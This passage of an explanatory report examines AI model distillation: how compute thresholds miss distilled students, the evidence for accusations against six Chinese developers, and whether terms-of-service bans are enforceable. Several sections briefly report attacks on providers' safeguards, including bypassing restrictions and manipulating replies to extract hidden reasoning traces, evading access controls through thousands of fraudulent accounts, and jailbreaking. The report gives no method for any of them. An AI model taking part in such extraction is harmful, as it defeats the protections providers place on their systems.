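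In the example, however, these rules give three different results for the same student, depending on where the teacher came from. If the company trained the teacher itself, the teacher's 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP counts and the student is over the threshold. If the company bought the replies from a rival, it counts only the compute used to answer its queries, about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and the student is far below the threshold. If the teacher was another developer's open-weight model, the teacher's training is exempt, and the company counts only the compute it used to run the model. The rules therefore work well against a developer that conceals a large teacher and releases only a small product, but they hardly affect companies that distill another developer's model.

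Casper and colleagues anticipate some ways of exploiting the exemption. They suggest that a developer should still count a model that it openly released within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise, it could publish a teacher and distil it the next day without counting the teacher's compute. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so a firm could not avoid the count by putting the teacher in one subsidiary and the student in another.

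They also recommend a cost threshold, partly because a customer knows what it paid for queries even when it can't tell how much compute they used. A cost threshold doesn't help with distillation because the sums are too small. At Anthropic's early-2026 list prices, the 5 billion tokens in the example cost $75,000 to $125,000.

### Changing the threshold for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies for distillation. A law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, however little compute the student used. Alternatively, it could set a lower threshold for distilled models, because distillation reduces the compute needed. They estimate the reduction at up to about a factor of ten, which would lower the American threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the European one to 10<sup>24</sup>.

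Lowering the US threshold tenfold, to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would still not catch the example student, which used 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 48 times less than its teacher. The student would exceed the lower European threshold.

The estimate of the compute saving is also rough. Pistillo and Villalobos base it largely on students much smaller than their teachers, such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. A smaller student takes less compute, but these examples don't show that it kept all of the teacher's ability. In their comparison of models with equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute. They acknowledge that most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

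A rule that covered every student of a frontier teacher would catch the example without any estimate of savings. But unless the rule also set a minimum amount of teacher data or tested the student's capabilities, it would cover a hobbyist's small chatbot as well as a serious competitor. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes distillation as common practice in AI development, so the number of covered models could be very large. The authority would also have to know which teacher a developer used, and a company trying to avoid a licence has little reason to disclose it.

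Pistillo and Villalobos separately propose counting fine-tuning only if it uses more than 15% of the model's original training compute. They derive this from a study of pretraining in which 14.4% more compute reduced a model's prediction error by about 2%, the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from noise. The limit would spare regulators from tracking tens of thousands of minor variants of popular open models, but it would also exclude nearly all distillation. In the example, fine-tuning used 0.03% of the pretraining compute, and the company would have to train on 2.25 trillion teacher tokens to reach 15%. The study measured the effect of training on additional ordinary text, but a teacher's worked solutions can improve a model far more per operation, as s1 showed.

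### Thresholds as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a filter that selects models for closer examination, "rather than an end in and of itself". Regulators can estimate compute before training and verify it afterward, and a high threshold avoids burdening universities and small companies. If a model exceeds the threshold but an examination shows it is harmless, regulators can exempt it from further requirements.

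The defence that compute thresholds are only a first filter works better for models they wrongly include than for those they wrongly leave out. If regulators examine only models above the threshold, they won't examine a distilled model below it, however dangerous it may be. The EU's threshold works as a filter because the Commission can also designate models below it. In California and New York, the threshold alone defines a frontier model, so there is no second stage for adding models it misses.

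A compute threshold can still give a regulator useful information about distilled models, because examining the teacher shows which dangerous abilities its students might acquire, possibly months before they do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly argues that scrutiny of the largest models gives society time to prepare defences before their capabilities spread. That time depends on how quickly the distiller works, and is short if a student appears within weeks of its teacher.

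Distillation is also only one reason a fixed threshold goes out of date. The same article cites research estimating that better algorithms have been equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. The student's training compute in the example is one-sixteenth of the threshold, a gap of four doublings. At that rate, developers could match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP models with the student's compute in about three years without a teacher. Using more compute on each answer can also substitute for training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and a small student takes less compute to run this way than its teacher.

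Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover many more ordinary models. Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites an Epoch AI projection that even the current threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will cover about 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She would replace the threshold with a definition based on capabilities, which a federal body would update regularly.

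## Which firms have been accused of distilling rivals' models, and on what evidence?

Since January 2025, American AI companies and officials have accused six Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). There is fairly good evidence that people connected with these companies collected large numbers of outputs from American models, although most of it is account records that only the accusers have seen. There is much less evidence that the outputs were used to train particular models. In the most detailed government account, some of the American models were released after the Chinese models they supposedly helped to train.

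### DeepSeek in 2025

The first major accusation followed DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API a few months earlier. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, told OpenAI. The timing is suggestive because OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and they described the connection to DeepSeek only as the researchers' belief.

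David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that Sacks did not describe the evidence and that OpenAI declined to provide any details. OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks, saying it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Bloomberg.

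In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models in breach of their terms of service. The committee relied on meetings with American companies and on a statement from OpenAI. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions to extract reasoning from its models, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. It also said that the reasoning and phrasing of DeepSeek's R1 resembled those of its own models. The committee published the statement without the account records or text comparisons behind it, so outsiders could test only the claim about phrasing.

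A second accusation arose after DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025. Sam Paech, an Australian developer who tests models' writing, posted an analysis in which the new version favoured many of the same words and expressions as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Anyone could repeat his comparison, since both models were available to the public, but it showed only a resemblance, from which Paech inferred the training.

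DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have learned from them indirectly. This could explain some of the resemblance in phrasing. DeepSeek's answer doesn't address OpenAI's other claim, about grading and filtering data, because a developer can use a rival's model for both without copying its reasoning.

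### The companies' account records

In a February 2026 memo to the same committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new methods of avoiding its defences, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The memo also said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways to hide where their requests came from, Tech Digest reported. If OpenAI identified the accounts correctly, this is good evidence that the employees knew they lacked permission. But it doesn't by itself show distillation, because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, and a programmer there who only wants help with code also has to hide their location.

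Google reported its own case that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's account, published on 23 February, alleged distillation on a far larger scale and gave more detail. The table combines Anthropic's figures for the first three companies with those from its later letter about Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | Stated basis for naming the company |
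|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting of politically sensitive answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | Request metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing of product plans |
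| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents' reasoning | None reported |

Anthropic had "high confidence" in its first three attributions and said that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It published none of the metadata, which is the information that accompanies a request, such as the account, the time and the network address. It has plausible reasons for withholding this, since the details would include personal data and would help distillers hide better. But the public has to trust Anthropic on the most important step in the argument, which is linking an account to a company.

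Just Security treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. Two companies with separate customer records both identified DeepSeek, which makes a mistake less likely. But their findings may not be fully independent, because Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and that partners helped with some of its attributions. If one company wrongly linked a group of accounts to DeepSeek and shared the indicators, another could repeat the error.

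Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Together the accounts averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, or roughly 1,150 per account over the whole campaign. The three earlier campaigns had used about 24,000 accounts in total, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. One busy programmer could easily send that many requests, so the number per account is weak evidence. The case depends on whether Anthropic correctly identified thousands of accounts as working together.

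The letter blames "operators affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, a phrase that could cover employees, contractors or resellers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic also asked the government for clearer antitrust rules so that American developers could share more information, continued controls on chip exports, and penalties against distillers. Anthropic's interest in these policies is a reason to want someone else to check the count, though not a reason to think that it invented the campaign.

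Alibaba had no comment. A few weeks later it banned employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, effective 10 July. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that security researchers had alleged that the tool contained hidden code to detect users in China or at Chinese AI developers. If they were right, Anthropic may have had more information about who was using Claude than it has described in public. The ban suggests that some Alibaba employees had been using Claude Code for ordinary work.

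### From collecting outputs to training a model

A count of 13 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and one reply, shows heavy use of Claude but not what the customer did with the replies. A Chinese developer might use Claude to write its own software, or to compare Claude with its own models on standard tests. Neither use would be distillation, though both would break Anthropic's rules, because the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

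The resellers that supplied access also had other customers. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Anthropic therefore had to decide which exchanges to count, and it has not published its method. Its totals could be too high if it counted requests from the resellers' other customers, or too low if it missed some accounts.

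The content of the requests is better evidence of purpose than their number. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. It also asked for versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders that censors would accept. An ordinary customer probably wouldn't need large quantities of either, but both would be useful for training a Chinese reasoning model.

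Anthropic published one sample prompt, which it says approximates those it saw. The prompt is an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic accepts that thousands of honest customers might write something similar. It found the prompts suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Outside researchers could judge this claim better if they had a large sample of the prompts, with account details removed.

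Even outputs collected for training may never be used to train a finished model. The developer might filter out most of them or abandon the experiment, and Lambert suspects that DeepSeek's use of Claude was no more than a small trial. Anthropic came closest to connecting collection with training in the case of MiniMax. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was working on, and found that the timing matched the company's public product plans. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model also suggests that it wanted the outputs for training, since a company that only wanted programming help would probably not have moved so much of its traffic so quickly. Proving that the outputs affected MiniMax's model would require the company's training records or tests of the model.

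### The American government's list

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in an April 2026 memo to federal agencies. A State Department cable then asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reports that the cable concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may have drawn on Anthropic's findings rather than separate evidence.

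A longer list of companies came on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This is a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, which also recommends defences to American developers. It adds StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 at the latest. They list the American models that each company used and, in several cases, the Chinese model it was building:

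- Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.
- Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' programming, customer-service dialogue and image creation.
- MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model.
- StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models for Step 4.
- Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and had also used Claude Opus.

The agencies don't explain how they know any of this. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it may have evidence from inside the Chinese companies, which would make the advisory important independent support for OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims. But the agencies may have mostly compiled what American developers had told them, in which case the advisory adds little.

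The agencies say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this alleges awareness, not direction. The agencies make a stronger claim about the companies, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how all six build their models. That doesn't follow, since a company can collect a lot of cheap data without depending on it. The advisory also reports that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and review its own software, so at least some of the traffic had another purpose.

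One way to check the advisory independently is to compare the models' release dates. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, but later updated both. For each American model on the advisory's list, the table shows the first version of V3 or R1 released after it.

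| American model on the list | Release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
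| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI did not use. The agencies probably meant the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025, though "GPT-4 Mini" might be GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

Most of the list therefore can't apply to the original R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025. The last four models in the table came out after R1's final update, so they can't have been used to train any version of R1. DeepSeek could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, if the agencies count that as a "V3 model", but only after September 2025, well outside the period the agencies gave. It could have used GPT-5 for V3.1 only in the two weeks before V3.1's release. It could also have used the Gemini previews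 for the May update of R1, the version Paech thought was trained on Gemini's output.

The dates in MiniMax's entry also conflict. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, but Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's supposed teachers, until 18 November. The agencies may have meant M2.1, which followed in December.

The agencies most likely combined a long list of models that DeepSeek had queried with a short list of DeepSeek's best-known products. DeepSeek may well have collected outputs from all twelve queried models. But the advisory also names the models that DeepSeek trained and when it trained them, which outsiders can check. When some of these details are wrong, it's reasonable to be less confident in the details that only the agencies can see. The list of queried models also omits o1, the model at the centre of the suspicions about R1 in 2025.

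Moonshot's entry also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone may download it and train on its outputs, so its presence in a list of "malicious" distillation suggests that the agencies did not separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The accusation about Fable 5 and Kimi K3 first appeared on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released K3, when Kratsios wrote on X that the company had distilled Fable to develop it. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch between several means of access. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, he gave no details of how the government knew. A provider would not normally learn about a customer's internal software from the requests it receives, so the government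 may have had intelligence from another source.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported a sarcastic reply to the government's claims from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He wrote that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Several AI experts also called the claims political or reckless, and objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

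Xian's dates are incomplete, because the July date is when Fable 5 was re-released. Anthropic first released the model in June, about five weeks before K3, and withdrew it on 12 June because of the export controls. Moonshot could therefore have had access to the model for about three days in June and another two weeks in July.

His argument also assumes that Moonshot would have had to train the whole model after Fable came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's replies only in a short final round of fine-tuning, though it's hard to believe that data from those few weeks produced most of K3's ability. The agencies later said that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data for K3, which is compatible with either a small or a large effect on that ability.

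OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, reporting that it had found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning by manipulating their replies. It said the operators had not broken into any database or seen other customers' conversations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that low-level activity began on 1 July and rose until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI recorded 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, and OpenAI says it then stopped the campaign entirely.

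This is tiny compared with the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates. But the prompts were meant to elicit complete reasoning traces, which are more useful to a distiller than ordinary answers. Most of the activity also came after Moonshot had released K3, too late to affect that model. If Moonshot was collecting training data, it was probably for a later model.

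OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on Moonshot's behalf, but said it did not know whether all of the activity was related. Some press coverage left out these qualifications. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported only that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its models. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and refused to say more "for security reasons". Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so Moonshot's people were not the only ones able to find it. OpenAI described the campaign as "consistent with" distillation. That wording fits the evidence, because OpenAI could see the traces leave but not what anyone trained on them.

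### What Chinese documents show

The evidence outsiders can check most easily comes from Chinese researchers. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's version of the story, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the documents describe using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. They also describe software to automate the work and specialist staff to prepare the results for training.

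Three of the papers describe the whole path from an American teacher to a Chinese student:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the replies, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
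- In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

In these papers, the people who trained the student models name the teacher they used, whereas with the account records a company has to be inferred from a network address. The Alibaba paper is the most telling, because Alibaba's researchers published it a year before the campaign that Anthropic alleges and seem to have seen nothing shameful in the method. The papers do not prove the larger accusations. They describe research projects with thousands of examples, while Anthropic alleges millions of exchanges meant for commercial models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs for competing models, but with exceptions, so some of this work may have been permitted.

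Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to spread AI through the economy. A manufacturing policy that eight agencies issued in January 2026 supports it by name. None of the documents contains an instruction to distil American models. This fits the American agencies' cautious wording about the Chinese state's awareness, although a government would be unlikely to publish an instruction to break foreign companies' rules.

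### The replies and the charge of a double standard

The accused companies have said very little. The Next Web reported that none of the six answered requests for comment on the September advisory, and Xian was writing on his own account on X. DeepSeek's statement to *Nature* remains the most specific denial, and it covers only R1 and OpenAI. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that explained how it had really used Claude might have to admit breaking the access rules even if it had never trained a model on the replies.

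China's Ministry of Commerce replied at greater length in July 2026. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a spokesperson said that the claims about Chinese developers "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis. The spokesperson argued that the gap between the American and Chinese releases was extremely short and that some Chinese models were already among the world's best. The first argument partly counters the claim about Fable 5, as Xian's does. The second doesn't rebut the accusations, since a developer can distil a rival's model and also do excellent work of its own.

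On 9 September, the ministry responded to the advisory by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and promising countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chinese officials had been milder in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitment, according to an American official whom Reuters interviewed.

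In its July statement the ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any. Some surely have, but DeepSeek published R1 under a model licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American company that trains on R1's outputs has permission. The American complaint, by contrast, is about companies that lacked permission and used false accounts.

Testimony from within the American industry better supports the charge of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, was asked while testifying in his 2026 case against OpenAI whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. He said that AI companies generally distil one another and, when pressed, answered "Partly". That is an admission about xAI, though the NSA, CISA and FBI also list its Grok 4 among DeepSeek's targets. His remark is weaker evidence about other developers, because he is a rival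 of OpenAI and a general statement doesn't establish that any one of them broke another's terms. If he is right, American developers object to the scale and concealment of the Chinese campaigns, or to who ran them, more than to distillation itself.

An older form of the objection is that the accusers built their own models on other people's work without permission. When OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in January 2025, Gizmodo found it "deeply funny", since OpenAI had once admitted that ChatGPT could not exist without free access to copyrighted work. CyberScoop made the same point about the industry in July 2026, noting that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of taking other people's writing without consent or payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

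American developers can answer that reading a public web page differs from opening thousands of fake accounts to obtain a service they have refused to sell. The distinction has some merit, but it doesn't apply to pirated books, and many websites had also forbidden the copying of their pages. The objection therefore weakens the developers' claim to have been wronged, but it doesn't affect whether Moonshot or Alibaba collected their models' outputs. It also matters less to a regulator, who would want to know whether an unexamined model had acquired dangerous abilities.

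## Can bans on distillation in terms of service be enforced?

The main American AI developers all forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. These bans are terms of service, so they bind a customer who accepts them but probably not a company that gets the outputs from someone else. Copyright, trade secret and computer-misuse law could in principle apply to that company, but each is poorly suited to distillation. In practice, developers have mostly enforced the bans only by closing accounts.

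### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid consumers to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Distillers need large volumes of output, so the terms for businesses and API customers matter more. The table compares these terms in OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence) is the new name of xAI, the maker of Grok. The entry on who owns Gemini's output comes from the 2024 version of Google's terms.

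| Provider | What the customer may not do | Does the ban cover models that don't compete? | Who owns the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services | No | The customer |
| Anthropic | Access the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | No | The customer, but Anthropic assigns its own rights only to customers who comply |
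| Google | Use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" | No | Google makes no claim |
| SpaceXSI | Use output "to train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" | Yes, unless the order form permits it | The customer |

OpenAI and SpaceXSI restrict what customers do with the output, even if they decide on that use later, while Anthropic and Google restrict the purposes for which customers use the service. A company might use Claude to answer support questions for a year, then train a rival chatbot on the saved replies. The company could argue that it never accessed Claude to build a competitor. Anthropic could reply that the same clause also forbids duplicating its services.

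None of the terms defines "compete". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models to almost every kind of customer, so nearly any commercial language model competes with them to some degree. OpenAI does allow customers to train models that classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell them. A hospital could therefore have GPT label 50,000 letters and train a small in-house model to sort the rest. It would need SpaceXSI's permission to do the same with Grok. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) similarly barred customers from using its services to develop any machine learning models, but its Gemini API terms of May 2024 barred only the development of competing models.

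A customer can own a model's output and still not be free to train on it. The most detailed legal study of these clauses is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. It compares the restriction to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they learned from it. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably own neither their models' outputs nor, in any clear sense, the models' weights, so contracts are their main way to try to control either.

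### Whether the contract reaches the distiller

If a reseller opens accounts with a provider, accepts its terms and sells the replies to a second company, the distiller, which trains a student model on them, the reseller has broken its contract. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access to their accounts or sell API keys, and Anthropic forbids them to resell its services without approval or to help anyone else train a competing model. But the distiller never accepted any terms, and as Henderson and Lemley put it, the terms do not "run with" the output. A company that collects replies other people have posted online hasn't accepted the terms either.

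Providers have tried to bind people who use their models through a reseller. SpaceXSI requires business customers to impose terms on their own users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. But its agreement also states that it has no direct contract with those users. If one of them broke the reseller's terms by distilling the model, the reseller, not SpaceXSI, would be entitled to sue, and the reseller has no reason to sue a customer for using what it sold them. OpenAI holds customers responsible for what their users do, but this also gives OpenAI a claim only against the reseller.

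Amazon's cloud service, by contrast, is authorised to resell Claude. Companies that buy Claude through it accept Anthropic's own commercial terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, so Anthropic has a contract with each of them.

A provider could try two other arguments against the distiller. If the reseller opened the accounts on the distiller's instructions, a court might treat it as the distiller's agent and hold the distiller to the contract. Otherwise, the provider could claim that the distiller knowingly induced the reseller to break its contract, which most American states treat as a civil wrong. Both arguments require proof of what the distiller knew or ordered. The provider's records would show the requests, but probably not the messages between the distiller and the reseller.

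### What a provider could recover

Even a successful claim against the reseller might yield little. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the reseller paid $100,000 for the 5 billion tokens in the earlier distillation example, Anthropic could recover at most that amount, even if the student model took millions of dollars of business from Claude. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, so a court might set it aside if the reseller had committed fraud.

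OpenAI's business agreement gives it a stronger position. A customer who breaks the restrictions can be liable for lost profits, and the 12-month limit does not apply to wilful misconduct. A reseller that knowingly supplies a competitor probably falls under that exception. SpaceXSI's terms contain similar exceptions for fraud and wilful misconduct.

OpenAI would still have to prove how much profit it lost. It would need to identify customers who left for the student model and show that they would have stayed if the distiller hadn't had OpenAI's outputs. Researchers have not managed to separate the effect of distilled data from the rest of a Chinese developer's work, and the distiller could argue that an open-weight teacher would have served almost as well. OpenAI's direct loss is also hard to identify, since the reseller paid for every token.

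OpenAI and Anthropic can both ask a court to order a customer to stop, without going to arbitration first. An order against the reseller would cut off the supply of new outputs but do little about a student model the distiller had already trained.

Enforcing the terms against a reseller outside the United States is even harder, because the provider has to identify the reseller despite false names and addresses and then collect any damages abroad. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, which may help a little against a Chinese company because China has joined the main treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards.

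### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

In the United States, contracts are mostly a matter of state law, but federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This stops states from recreating protections that Congress chose to withhold. A ban on training on text that nobody owns is arguably such a protection, because training requires copying the text, which copyright law allows. The usual reply is that a contractual right is not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone.

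American courts disagree about whether a company can use a contract to ban copying of material in which it holds no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence against a man who had copied telephone listings from a CD-ROM, although nobody could hold copyright in the listings. In 2022, an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim against Google by the website Genius, whose terms forbade commercial copying of the song lyrics it had transcribed. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that its claim was too much like a copyright claim.

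Henderson and Lemley think recent decisions have made preemption a more serious threat to AI companies' terms. They expect bans on competition to do worse in court than bans on harmful uses such as disinformation. *Shadow Derivatives*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how AI vendors increasingly use standard contracts to control what others can learn from their systems, even though the law has deliberately left that knowledge unowned.

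If a court found the ban preempted, the provider would lose even its claim against the reseller for helping to train a competing model. The separate rules against sharing accounts or giving false registration details would probably survive, because they govern access to the service rather than copying of its output.

### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright would be a powerful tool if it applied, because it binds even people who have no contract with the provider, but it protects only work with a human author. Sokhansanj explains that outputs qualify only if a person contributed enough to them, and a distiller's automated prompts and the model's replies are unlikely to meet that standard. Even if some replies did qualify, the provider would usually not hold the rights. OpenAI and SpaceXSI assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer, who in the example is the reseller.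 Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, so it might keep them when a customer breaks the terms, but that doesn't help if it never had a copyright.

A provider could own copyright in the software that runs its model, but the distiller doesn't copy that software. Patents are also a poor fit, because training on a model's replies does not by itself use a patented method.

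Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike contract law, it can apply to a buyer who knew that the seller had obtained the secret by improper means. The distiller in the example could therefore be liable even though it never dealt with the provider. Identifying a secret is difficult, though, because anyone with an account can see the model's ordinary replies.

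The most useful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public request quotes online from its database of life-insurance prices, and a competitor's program collected millions of them. A federal appeals court in Atlanta allowed the trade secret claim to go ahead, although the individual quotes were public. It reasoned that the collection as a whole could still be secret, and that using a program to gather far more quotes than a person could by hand might be improper.

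A provider could make a similar argument about a distiller that uses thousands of false accounts to collect millions of replies. However, Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, so collecting enough of them reproduced a substantial part of it. A language model generates its replies on request, and 5 billion tokens of them are not a copy of its weights. Sokhansanj also notes that the case involved alleged copying of software code. He thinks a trade secret claim against mass distillation, as the developers describe it, is very unlikely to succeed under current law.

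Hidden reasoning traces would make a stronger trade secret case, because providers take steps to keep them from customers. Sokhansanj accepts that obtaining them in full would change his analysis. If OpenAI can show that the campaign it reported in September extracted them, it would have a stronger claim than a provider that lost only ordinary replies. The most similar lawsuit so far included a trade secret claim over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before the court considered its validity. Observers had thought the claim weak.

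### Computer-misuse law

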